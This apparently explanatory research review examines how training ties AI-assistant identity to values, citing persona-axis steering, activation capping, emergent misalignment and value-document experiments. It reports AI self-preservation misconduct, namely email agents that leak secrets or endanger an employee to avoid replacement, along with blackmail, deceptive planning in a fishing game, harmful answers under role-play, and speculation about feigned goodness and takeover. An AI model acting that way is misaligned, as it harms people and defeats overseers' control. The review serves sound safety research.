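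Marks and colleagues accept part of this. They say that post-training refines a character as well as selecting it, and that equating fine-tuning with Bayesian updating is somewhat too strong. They also cite evidence that a small share of a trained model's features, under 1% in one study, don't exist in its base version. But they argue that training tends to reuse what is already there, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and arms. They haven't noticed the persona selection model become worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they expect that much more post-training could weaken it.

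The dispute matters for whether a trait comes to signal an AI assistant. A character chosen from pretraining keeps its existing associations, both from character to trait and from trait to character. Traits that post-training builds from nothing have no earlier associations, so any link from them back to the assistant would have to come from somewhere else.

The assistant's traits may also affect what a model writes for other characters. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations, it consistently favoured the outcome that the assistant would prefer, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes similar probabilities.

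In one explanation that Marks and colleagues consider, the assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes, including other characters. If a value leaked this way, the model would also assign it a higher probability in people, making it weaker evidence that a character is an AI assistant.

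## What happens to values when the assistant identity weakens

If the assistant's values spread to every character a model writes, they should persist when the model stops playing the assistant. Under the inverse link, a value belongs only to the assistant and should disappear with that character. That loss would matter for safety because users can draw a model out of its usual character, sometimes without meaning to.

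How much a model loses depends on who replaces the assistant. Suppose it writes as the assistant with probability w and as some other character the rest of the time. The probability that a reply shows value X is then

$$P(X) = w\,P(X \mid A) + (1-w)\,P(X \mid \text{not } A)$$

If 90% of the assistant's replies show X and 20% of other characters' replies do, lowering w from 99% to 50% cuts the overall share of replies that show X from 89% to 55%. If 90% of the other characters' replies also show X, the overall share stays at 90%.

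### Locating the assistant among 275 characters

To study this, researchers need to measure how far a model has moved from its assistant identity. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found such a measure in the internal activity of three open models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 (27 to 70 billion parameters).

Lu and colleagues instructed each model to play 275 characters and collected 1,200 answers per character. Another language model checked which answers stayed in character. They averaged the model's internal activity over those answers to get a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each character. They then looked for the direction along which these vectors varied most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, and the default assistant was almost at the same end as the consultants.

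They define the Assistant Axis more simply, as the difference between two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

The first term is the model's average activity when it answers as itself, and the second is its average activity across the characters it fully played. A reply's position on the axis is how far its activity extends in the direction of v.

v includes everything that distinguishes the default assistant from the average character, such as its calm tone, its harmlessness and its habit of calling itself an AI. The axis therefore measures the whole assistant persona, and AI identity is only one part of it. In base models, AI identity may not be part of the axis at all. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the assistant end and had them complete "My job is to", the models increasingly described supportive professions such as therapist and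 consultant. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis starts out as a direction for helpful people and becomes associated with AI during post-training. If so, a base model given text from an unusually helpful speaker should be more likely to predict that the speaker is a counsellor than a chatbot.

### Steering, and what it does to behaviour

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis controls self-description by giving the models 50 jobs that suit an assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, and asking questions like "What is your name?" Normally the models accepted the job but still said they were language models. When pushed away from the assistant end, Qwen 3 introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Llama 3.3 invented human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma 2 preferred nonhuman ones. Some nonhuman identities were still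 machines, with names like "AccountBot". When pushed further, the models tended to become mystical or theatrical.

Models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time across 1,100 prompts telling them to play someone likely to help with a harmful request, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the requests alone. Steering towards the assistant reduced the rate considerably, mostly because the models redirected the request to something safe. Steering away raised it only slightly, although it had little room to rise.

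Another experiment is more informative about the inverse link. Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening exchanges in which a model played one of the 275 characters, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. Characters near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, how often the answers were harmful depended on the character. For example, the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, though both were about equally far from the assistant. Across all the openings, position and harm had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm.

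This seems to fit the formula above better than the idea that a value disappears along with the assistant identity. A model that stops playing the assistant takes on the values of the character it plays next, and some of those characters are kind.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found that a model uses some of the same internal representations to make choices when it plays different characters. They trained a linear probe to predict from a model's activity which of two tasks it would choose. A probe trained on the helpful assistant also predicted the choices of other characters, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the assistant's. In Gemma 3, they could also use the probe's direction to change the model's choices. So the model may represent preference in much the same way for every character,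 while the character determines which tasks are preferred.

### Holding the model in place

Lu and colleagues also developed activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far from the assistant. At certain layers, it replaces the activity h with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here v has length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, capping moves a model at 3 up to 5 and leaves a model at 7 unchanged. The researchers set τ close to the average position of ordinary assistant replies.

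Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary of the work), without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the models still gave about two-fifths as many harmful answers as before, so keeping a model near the assistant on this axis doesn't guarantee the assistant's values.

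Models also drift from the assistant identity when no one asks them to play a part. Lu and colleagues had other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant identity when helping with code or writing, but drifted when users confided in them about emotional problems or pressed them on whether they were conscious. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user who believed they were awakening a new kind of mind and whose family had become worried. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously.

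However, coding doesn't always keep a model in its assistant persona. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured persona drift in 23 models from ten organisations during long agentic coding sessions. Some models drifted almost immediately, and one hardly drifted at all. Compacting the earlier part of a session didn't reliably undo the drift, but a single "anchor" largely restored the assistant's manner.

### Does behaviour bring the assistant back?

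Steering shows that changing a model's position on the axis changes its conduct. For the reverse link, conduct would have to change the position.

Lu and colleagues come closest with a conversation in which Qwen played a broker of inside information. The role moved it far from the assistant, and it gave unethical advice. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. As Qwen answered them, it moved back into the assistant's range. When the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated trials, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

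Explaining things helpfully may have revived the assistant persona and its values. But the user's questions had changed along with Qwen's answers, and the questions alone may have brought the values back. In the simulated conversations, the content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. To isolate the effect of the model's own conduct, researchers could keep the user's messages fixed and replace the model's earlier answers with kinder or crueller ones. Even then, a move towards the assistant end could mean that the model was writing more like a human consultant.

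### Training a model to deny being an AI

Another way to weaken AI identity is to train it away. *What am I, if not an AI?* describes doing this with two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using reinforcement learning on about 200 identity questions. Another model scored each answer. Avoiding any suggestion of being an AI counted for 60% of the reward, and engagement and coherence counted for 20% each. The training didn't specify who the model should be instead.

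Mistral usually became a Catholic American woman, often called Maria. Llama became various working-class Americans with outdoor lives, such as a park ranger called Emily. Both denied being artificial when asked directly. When the question ruled out being human, Mistral said it was a house cat and Llama named various wild animals.

The retrained models' opinions changed too. Each model answered 40 questions three times. Of these, 35 were about religion, immigration, guns and other political or social subjects, and five were factual controls. The original models avoided taking sides, but the retrained ones answered directly and moved towards progressive positions on most subjects.

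Developers train assistants to be politically neutral, so the loss of neutrality fits the inverse link. But the reward for engaging answers could have had the same effect. Before that reward was added, the models had settled into flat denials and evasive replies, so it clearly influenced how they answered. Training a third version to be engaging and coherent, with no penalty for mentioning AI, would show how much of the change came from losing the assistant identity.

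The experiment also provides little evidence about which characters replace an assistant in general. Mistral's consistent answers all came from one trained model, and another training run might have produced a different character. The opinion questions didn't test honesty or willingness to cause harm, so these models may have kept most of the assistant's other values.

### When bad conduct disturbs identity

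Work on emergent misalignment offers better evidence that a model's conduct affects its identity. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou et al., 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 and Seed-OSS on material such as bad medical advice or unpopular tastes in art, then asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times.

The original models gave essentially one or two kinds of answer. Most of the fine-tuned models gave many different kinds and named their real developer less often. But GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still identified itself normally unless the researchers asked for the answer as a Python string.

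The researchers also tested self-recognition by showing each model an article with two summaries, one its own and one by Claude, and asking which it had written. After the fine-tuning, all but one combination of model and training data scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. General damage to the models doesn't fully explain this, because training Qwen on bad medical advice made it better at counting words even though its self-recognition fell sharply.

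So a model's behavior can change how it identifies itself, but this is the contrapositive link. Behaving badly made the models less likely to identify as their usual selves. The study doesn't show that behaving well makes a model identify as an AI. It also measured identity narrowly, by searching answers for names such as "ChatGPT" or "Alibaba", so a model that called itself an AI assistant without naming its maker would have failed.

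Tagade and colleagues then tried to strengthen models' identity by training them on 2,000 correct examples of self-recognition, and repeated the experiments with five random seeds. In GPT-4.1, the training almost removed existing misalignment, lowering the average of four measures from 0.49 to no more than 0.08. Training on correct medical advice, correct financial advice or general knowledge worked about as well, so self-recognition training isn't necessary to reverse misalignment.

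Self-recognition training looked more different from the other kinds of training when it came before the bad data. In GPT-4.1, it was the only one of the four kinds that reduced every measure of misalignment. It was also the most consistent across models, though not always the most effective. When the researchers assigned the right answers at random, the training confused models about their own writing, and Qwen and Seed-OSS became more misaligned than they did from the bad data alone. OpenAI's safety checks blocked the confused versions of GPT-4.1, so the researchers couldn't test them.

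*Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier account of this work, includes a control for the format of the task. Training Qwen and Seed-OSS to pick the longer summary had little effect on misalignment, so the format wasn't what made self-recognition training help. The control doesn't work for GPT-4.1 because its own summaries were consistently longer, so picking the longer summary meant picking its own. We also can't tell from this control why training on random answers caused harm. Testing that would require randomising the answers to a question unrelated to authorship.

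### The prompt that names Qwen

The same project tested what happens when the assistant's name is absent during training. Qwen 2.5's chat software adds a system prompt that begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" unless the data includes one. Tagade and colleagues removed this prompt from the fine-tuning data but left it in the tests. Misalignment fell for all three kinds of bad data, and by more than half for risky financial advice.

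Training with the prompt may have linked the bad conduct to Qwen's identity, so that naming Qwen in the test brought it out. This would be a forward link from an identity to bad behaviour. But any text that appeared in both training and testing might have had the same effect. In the comments on the earlier account, the researchers said they hadn't tried prompts with other meanings. They suspected the meaning was largely unimportant and even gibberish might work if post-training had used it consistently. One reader questioned whether the effect was statistically significant and reported getting misalignment from the same model with an empty system prompt. The result is therefore weak evidence about identity.

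### Dispositions that rest on beliefs about other people

A model's behavior may also depend on what it believes about everyone else. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3-32B on each of four versions of a set of documents about how people use AI chatbots. Each copy saw about 12,000 documents based on the same 1,625 tasks and settings, but the users' motives differed between versions. Most users wanted to help others in the prosocial version and to exploit them in the antisocial version. The other two versions described people pursuing their own legitimate goals or simply finishing a task.

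In a game that tests trust, the model has $10 and chooses how much to send to another player. The amount triples, and the other player decides how much to return. After reading that a person had exploited others in ten earlier exchanges, prosocial models still sent $4.30 on average, while antisocial models sent 8 cents. But when a random device with the same record determined the return, antisocial models sent $7.19, so their behavior toward the person reflected distrust of people, not just reluctance to part with money.

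All the trained models had moved away from the assistant on Lu and colleagues' axis, and the antisocial ones had moved furthest. If that drift had caused the distrust, capping should have reduced the difference between the two groups. Instead the difference grew. These are the average amounts sent across 72 versions of the trust game:

| | Prosocial models | Antisocial models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
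| Without capping | $5.78 | $4.01 | $1.77 |
| With capping | $5.55 | $3.29 | $2.26 |

Capping also left the models' beliefs about users almost unchanged. In a separate test, steering along a direction that combined many roles and traits changed the amount sent by at most 9 cents.

Kumar and colleagues caution that these tests don't rule out every change of persona. The cap acts on one direction in eight of the later layers, and a model may also represent the assistant in other ways. The result also doesn't establish the inverse link. Capping shows that a model can become distrustful without leaving the assistant persona. To find out whether distrust survives when the model does leave, researchers would need to push it away from that persona.

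The study's fishing game comes closer to that. Each model played one of five villagers, with names such as Luke and Kate, who shared a lake and could talk between catches. If the group took too much, the fish would run out. When one antisocial model joined four copies of the original Qwen, this happened before the end of the year in all 15 trials. When one prosocial model joined instead, 14 of the 15 groups lasted the full 12 months. The antisocial model planned in private to mislead the others and made excuses in public. The researchers had to train the models further to follow the game's format, and they didn't measure how far the models were from the assistant identity during the game. Still, documents about chatbot users had changed how a model behaved when it played a fisherman.

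A belief about other people could carry over like this because it isn't a trait of the speaker. A model that learns that most people are out to exploit each other has reason to make both an assistant and a fisherman wary, whereas learning that assistants are suspicious gives it no reason to make a fisherman suspicious. Concern for animals could work the same way, since a model that has learned how much an injured bird suffers can use that knowledge when writing any character.

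The documents might still have affected the assistant's character by describing chatbots that help people do harm. To check this, Kumar and colleagues wrote a second antisocial set that avoided describing how assistants behave, and compared it with Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AIs. A judge rated the models' answers to the usual questions for emergent misalignment, with higher scores for better-aligned answers:

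| Training documents | Alignment score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 84 |
| Antisocial users | 23 |
| Antisocial users, assistants' behaviour left out | 30 |
| Misaligned AIs | 85 |

Here, the documents about people did far more damage than those about AIs. The second antisocial set wasn't entirely free of claims about AIs, since one document still described an AI system as optimised for a world of manipulation. The set also didn't reproduce every effect. In a game where the models could get nothing in return, those trained on this set gave a person $9.39 on average, three times as much as the first antisocial group.

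None of these studies weakened the assistant persona in a model that had learned a value specifically as something AI assistants hold. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's two sets of documents, one about compassionate AI systems and one that never mentions AI, would allow that test. Researchers could ask the models trained on each set how to move the foxes out of the park, then push both models away from the assistant persona by the same amount and ask again. If the value depends on AI identity, the model trained on the AI documents should lose more of its compassion.

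## Designing value data with direction in mind

A model may keep or lose its compassion when it stops playing the assistant, depending on how the developer worded the documents. When writing identity-linked value data, the developer chooses whom the documents describe, whether the identity or the value comes first, and whether the value is presented as one that people share. These choices affect different links between the identity and the value.

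### Which links to want

Nobody has trained the four links separately and compared the results, so the benefits and costs in this table are mostly inference:

| Link | Possible benefit | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | The assistant has the value | Little, if the value is a good one |
| Reverse | Acting well draws the model back to the assistant persona | The model takes kind people for AIs |
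| Contrapositive | Bad conduct seems out of character for an assistant | One lapse can change the character |
| Inverse | Villains in fiction are more convincing | Tutors, clerks and other roles lose the value |

Value data is meant to teach the forward link. A developer might also want the reverse link, so that a model that has drifted during a long role-play can recover. Such a model might do something honest, take the honesty as a sign that it is the assistant, and carry on as the assistant. In an ordinary chat the reverse link would add little, because the assistant marker already shows who is speaking. It would cause problems in other tasks, such as working out whether a person or another AI wrote an email.

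The contrapositive link is hard to avoid because it follows from the forward link, but a developer can weaken it. In the earlier example, the model assigned a 99% probability to an assistant showing the value and 20% to another speaker showing it, so one lapse divided the odds that the speaker was an assistant by 80. If the documents include assistants who occasionally slip and then put things right, so that the probability for assistants is 95%, a lapse divides the odds by only 16. Inoculation prompting also addresses this problem by changing what a lapse implies about the character.

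Kutasov and colleagues wrote about 12,000 stories with a similar idea in mind. The AIs in them set boundaries, stayed calm in difficult conversations and managed self-criticism. Adding the stories to other documents cut blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether these psychological skills mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

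Few developers are likely to want the inverse link. A model should be able to write a liar for a novelist, but it should still be honest when a company has it play a shop assistant called Emily. The risk that it won't be is greater when the training documents describe a narrower identity. Claude behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had another name, so Kutasov and colleagues also tried fiction about AIs in general. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs significantly reduced misconduct, although the stories weren't about the situations in the tests. This gives some experimental support for widening the subject of the documents from Claude to AIs in general.

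### Six sentences about honesty

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to admit its mistakes. Here are six ways to write the training data:

| Wording | Example | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI assistant admitted its mistake. | Honesty, given an AI assistant |
| Value first | The one who admitted the mistake was an AI assistant. | An AI assistant, given honesty |
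| No mention of AI | The pharmacist admitted her mistake. | Honesty, given a pharmacist |
| More than humans | AI assistants admit their mistakes more often than humans do. | Honesty and the comparison, given AI assistants |
| Like many people | Like many people, AI assistants admit their mistakes. | Honesty, given both people and AI assistants |
| First person | I admit my mistakes. | Honesty, given whoever "I" is |

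The last column follows from word order. The effect on what the model learns about assistants and people in general is less certain, and nobody has compared these six wordings in an experiment.

The comparison with humans matters because it affects the other half of the diagnostic value. Suppose the model expects assistants to admit mistakes 90% of the time whichever wording it reads, and believes what each sentence implies about people. With invented figures for people, the results would be:

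| Wording | Honest people | Diagnostic value of honesty | A lapse divides the odds of an assistant by | Honest replies if the model plays a person half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 60% | 1.5 | 4 | 75% |
| More than humans | 30% | 3 | 7 | 60% |
| Like many people | 80% | 1.1 | 2 | 85% |

Comparative wording strengthens the reverse, contrapositive and inverse links, while shared-value wording weakens all three without affecting the forward link. So for most values, developers should probably prefer wording like "like many people". Disparaging people could also be harmful in itself, given how much Kumar and colleagues' documents about exploitative users changed the way models treated others.

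"More than humans" may have a smaller effect than the table shows. Because "humans" comes at the end of the sentence, the model isn't trained to predict what humans do. It would have to turn "assistants more than humans" into "humans less than assistants", and Coda-Forno and colleagues' left-to-right model usually failed to reverse comparisons between nonsense words, even with special training. "Like many people" avoids this problem because people and assistants are both mentioned before honesty.

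A developer who does want a reverse link has to write some sentences with the value first, since a model reliably learns only the direction it practises. The mix of endings then determines how strong the link is. Say that a fraction f of the sentences beginning "The one who admitted the mistake was" end with an AI assistant, and the rest end with a person. If the model gives the AI ending a probability of q, its average loss on that choice is

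$$\ell(q) = -f \ln q - (1-f)\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest when q = f. If 30 of 100 such sentences end with an AI, the model should learn a probability of about 30%. If all of them do, it will learn that anyone who owns up is an AI, at least after those words.

The data also needs sentences that begin "The one who hid the mistake was". If 30% of these end with an AI, the same share as for the honest sentences, the model learns only how often such sentences mention AIs. If 10% do, the odds of an AI are about 3.9 times as high in the honest sentences as in the dishonest ones.

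The direction a first-person sentence trains depends on where it appears. In a chat, the assistant marker comes first, so "I admit my mistakes" trains the model to predict the value from the identity. In an unsigned diary entry, the same sentence associates honesty with an unnamed writer. Adding a few words can also change the direction. "As an AI assistant, I admit my mistakes" puts the identity first, while "I admit my mistakes because I'm an AI assistant" gives the model practice in predicting the identity from the value.

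Leaving AI out would avoid most of these complications, but Brazilek and Tidmarsh got a more compassionate assistant from the documents that mentioned AI. It seems reasonable to compromise by mixing sentences that put AI first, sentences that say "like many people", and sentences about honest pharmacists. It's also safer to write that assistants admit mistakes than that they don't hide them, because models can learn imperfectly from documents that contain negations, as Baines and colleagues note.

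### Giving the reasons

Documents can also explain why an assistant has a value. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested how such explanations affect what a model learns later. They wrote two model specs, which are developers' written descriptions of how their models should behave. Both contained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one attributed the preferences to the view that good things should be affordable, and the other to a liking for American culture.

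They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats expressing the cheese preferences. The copies then differed on subjects unrelated to cheese. One preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Each result is an average over four training runs. Models trained only on the documents showed these values more weakly, so the chats had strengthened whichever value the documents gave as the reason for the cheese preferences.

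The chats showed only preferences, yet the model came to express a value, so it seems to have inferred character from conduct. But documents can give a preference and its reason in either order, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can make this inference after reading only one order. The experiment also didn't measure whether liking cream cheese made the model more likely to think it was an AI.

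Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. They wrote a spec explaining, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, partly with ideas from Buddhist philosophy about impermanence. They then tested two larger models as company email agents that discover they may be replaced and could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent it. These are the rates of misconduct:

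| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

The chats were single exchanges without email tools, so the models had generalised to a very different setting. Without the 41 million tokens of documents, they needed 10 to 60 times as much chat data to do as well. The documents helped most when good examples were scarce. When Qwen3 had a large amount of chat data with written reasoning, its misconduct approached zero with or without the documents.

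In another comparison, Li and colleagues took the same five rules and added either the reasons for them or a longer list of detailed rules. Both additions reduced misconduct. The reasons worked better at preventing models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify causing harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the longer list and 2% with the reasons.

The reasons given for a behavior may also affect the inverse link, though nobody has tested this. Suppose the training data says that an AI assistant admits its mistakes because people can't correct an error they don't know about. That reason applies equally well to a pharmacist, but "because its developer trained it to" does not. A model that has learned the first reason has more grounds to be honest when it plays someone else.

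Explanations work better with examples. Baines and colleagues' documents covered seven clauses of their charter for ship dispatchers, but the later chats demonstrated only five. The documents raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses from 19% to 53%, and raised Gemma 3 27B's rate from 26% to 37%. The improvement was smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing a dispatcher applying them. So documents about honesty should both state that assistants are honest and show an assistant admitting to a particular mistake, such as misreading a dosage.

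The type of later training matters too. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma 4 model on examples that fitted both the charter and the profit motive, earlier training on the charter documents raised its charter-following by 34 percentage points. When they used reinforcement learning without thinking, the difference was only 8 points. Models that could think sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew.

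### Writing in the first person

Maiya and colleagues used first-person statements in their constitutions, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter", to shape the student model's replies in the assistant's turn of a chat. They used no documents about AI assistants. Their method trains the forward link from the assistant marker to the trait.

To measure the result, the researchers told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without saying which it had chosen. Another model then inferred the choice from the reply. From 25,000 such choices, the researchers ranked about 150 traits by how strongly the model preferred them. Training raised the scores of the intended traits and lowered those of their opposites. For example, the "loving" persona moved Llama 3.1 8B away from arrogance, while the malicious persona made it more argumentative and less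 remorseful. The scores also spread out, which means the models had stronger preferences than before.

This test doesn't show whether the traits came to signal an AI, and little in the training would have taught the models that. But the students' reflections on their own character, some of them written as Wikipedia-style biographies, could contain unprompted comparisons. A Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and contrasted itself with "many AIs built specifically for efficiency or precision". Training on text like that could teach a model to treat a relaxed manner as a sign of Llama and, if anything, as evidence against other AIs. Developers who let a model write its own character data should search it for such contrasts.

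First-person data might help with a weakness of third-person documents. After training on documents about Claude, Kutasov and colleagues' models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The models had learned about a character without fully adopting it. However, this difference remained when the later chats included answers that closely followed the constitution, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed it.

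### What the laboratories do

Anthropic trains Claude's values with both documents and chats. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as playing "a crucial role in our training process". According to Kutasov and colleagues, the company trains Claude on documents based on the constitution, then on carefully written answers to difficult questions, and then with reinforcement learning in varied settings. They report that it has applied these techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5. In their experiments, training on a large set of constitution documents and positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and similar gains lasted through reinforcement learning.

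Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of document, including some that follow the patterns "Anthropic wants Claude to be like X", "Empirically, Claude tends to be like X" and "Claude has a preference to do X". Claude comes before the trait in all three patterns, so these documents mainly train the forward link, from Claude to the trait. They also name Claude rather than AI assistants in general, which is a reason to include the stories about other AIs.

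In research reported in June 2026, Google DeepMind adapted these methods for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers trained the model on invented emails, blog posts and papers from a world in which Gemini has certain good traits, and then on chats that showed the traits. Training on the chats improved behaviour on all four safety tests, and training on the documents improved it on most of them. Early versions could list the traits when asked for important values but didn't reliably show them in conversation, so testing recall alone would have been misleading.

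The same researchers found that a model can overgeneralise from examples that are each reasonable. After they trained a model on chats in which it asked for clarification of vague requests, it also asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?". They attribute this to too much data of the form "if X then Y", which teaches a model to always do Y. Similarly, training on thousands of scenes in which an assistant admits an error might produce a model that apologises for correct answers. The researchers suspect that it helps to explain when a trait shouldn't apply, though they didn't test this separately.

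OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, as Maiya and colleagues note, but its published experiments are less favourable to value documents. OpenAI found that stories about aligned AIs had little effect beyond tests resembling the stories, whereas Jagadeesh and colleagues got broad improvements by rewarding good traits directly, without training on documents first. Rewarding the assistant's replies avoids the problem of word order, but gives the developer no direct way to train the reverse link, from a trait to AI assistants.

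### Checking the four links

A developer who has trained an honest assistant should find out what else the model learned. Four checks, none of which researchers have yet run together, would cover the four links:

| Check | What to do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided naming | End a story about an unnamed agent with "The agent was" | Reverse and contrapositive links |
| Multiple choice | Ask whether the agent is an AI assistant, a nurse, an accountant or a driver | The same links, though the forward link can also supply the answer |
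| Self-description | Put an honest or dishonest reply in the model's own turn, then ask what it is | The same links, applied to the model itself |
| Conduct under another role | Put the same dilemmas to the assistant and to a farmer it plays | Forward link in the assistant, inverse link in the farmer |

Each story needs three versions. In one the agent admits a mistake, in another it hides the mistake, and in a third no mistake occurs. If the model gives "an AI" a higher probability after the honest version than after the neutral one, it has a reverse link. If it gives "an AI" a lower probability after the dishonest version than after the neutral one, it has a contrapositive link. With only the honest and dishonest versions, the developer couldn't tell the two links apart.

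Each check also needs a control value that the developer didn't train, such as courage. Suppose training raises the probability of "an AI" from 20% to 32% after the honest story, and from 20% to 28% after a story about a brave agent. Then only 4 of the 12 percentage points are specific to honesty. The rest might come from a general habit of mentioning AI, or from the model associating AIs with anything admirable.

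Choosing the control is difficult. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on single values from Anthropic's constitution and measured how far each model shifted towards each of 66 values. For example, if a model's choices agreed with fairness 40% of the time before training for honesty and 70% afterwards, it had closed half the gap to 100% and scored 0.5 for fairness.

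These shifts correlated much more strongly with how similarly the model represented two values internally when acting on them (0.45) than with how similar the values' descriptions sounded (0.05). A developer should therefore use several control values, and choose them by the model's internal activity rather than by whether they sound unrelated to honesty.

For the role check, a farmer is a better choice than a con artist, because a model that lies as a con artist may just be acting the part well. Evaluators also need to check that the model stayed in the role. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that harmful persona prompts had less effect on the model they had trained for good traits. That is welcome in a product, but if a model stays honest by refusing to play the farmer, its honesty isn't evidence that it would play the farmer as honest.

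Some faults, such as changing an answer whenever a user objects, can't appear in a single reply, so Google DeepMind had an auditor model put pressure on Gemini over five turns. To test whether the contrapositive link shows up in behavior, a developer could insert one dishonest reply early in such a conversation and see whether later replies get worse on unrelated matters. Because ordinary fine-tuning can erode values, the developer should repeat all the checks on the finished model.

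### Far more capable systems

Some critics doubt that shaping a character will work at all for artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts for the sake of argument that today's assistants are characters chosen from pretraining. A model can play a kind assistant because it has read about many kind people, but it has read nothing by a real superintelligence, so it would have to extrapolate what a kind one would do about matters no human has thought of.

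People who became much more intelligent would also have to extrapolate their values, but through human learning and reflection. A model would do it through huge amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks like programming and mathematics. The essay argues that such different processes are unlikely to produce the same values, and that even a small difference could be disastrous.

Some fiction depicts benevolent superintelligences, such as the Minds in Iain Banks's Culture novels. Training on such fiction might affect what a model tries to be, but it can't show how a real superintelligence would reason, because humans wrote it.

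Readers of the essay raised other objections. One pointed out that humans enhancing themselves would have no kind superintelligence to copy either, so the argument casts doubt on human enhancement as well as AI. Another did not expect a model to suddenly have to guess how a superintelligence behaves, because developers would keep reinforcing its values as it improved, and those values would mostly persist. This reader saw a greater danger in a character that only pretends to be good and stops pretending once it is powerful. A third suggested using personas only to build trustworthy AI safety researchers of about human ability, since pretraining includes characters of that kind, and letting them work on the harder problem.

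The second reply depends on values surviving a lot of reinforcement learning, and the evidence for this is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues' improvements lasted, but the effect of OpenAI's documents mostly faded with reasoning training. Marks and colleagues consider it an open question how persona-like models remain as reinforcement learning increases. If models stop working like characters, good conduct could still make them predict the word "assistant", but there might be no assistant persona for it to bring back.

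*How persona training could fail* compares a trained model to an actor hired to copy someone whose parent is dying. The two behave identically until a doctor offers a cure for a hundred thousand dollars, which only the real child pays. The essay argues that giving up the chance to take over the world would be an enormous sacrifice of this kind for a superintelligence.

Baines and colleagues ran a modest version of this test by increasing the sacrifice required to follow the charter. Models whose later training was consistent with the charter kept following it as the sacrifice grew. When 2% of that training favoured profit, they followed it much less often when the sacrifice was larger. Checks on an assistant's honesty should therefore include cases where honesty has a serious downside, such as when admitting an error will lead the company to replace the assistant.

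*Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises the worry that capable models will recognise the documents as fabricated and come to distrust the people who made them. A reply to the essay recommends telling the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. The reply cites a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, which found that this kind of training worked about equally well whether or not a document's source seemed reliable. That result came from earlier models, and the worry is about later ones, but labelling the stories would take a developer little effort. However, a label such as "a story written to show how an AI assistant might behave" would mention the AI assistant at the start of every document, and so strengthen the link from "AI assistant" to X more than the link from X to "AI assistant".
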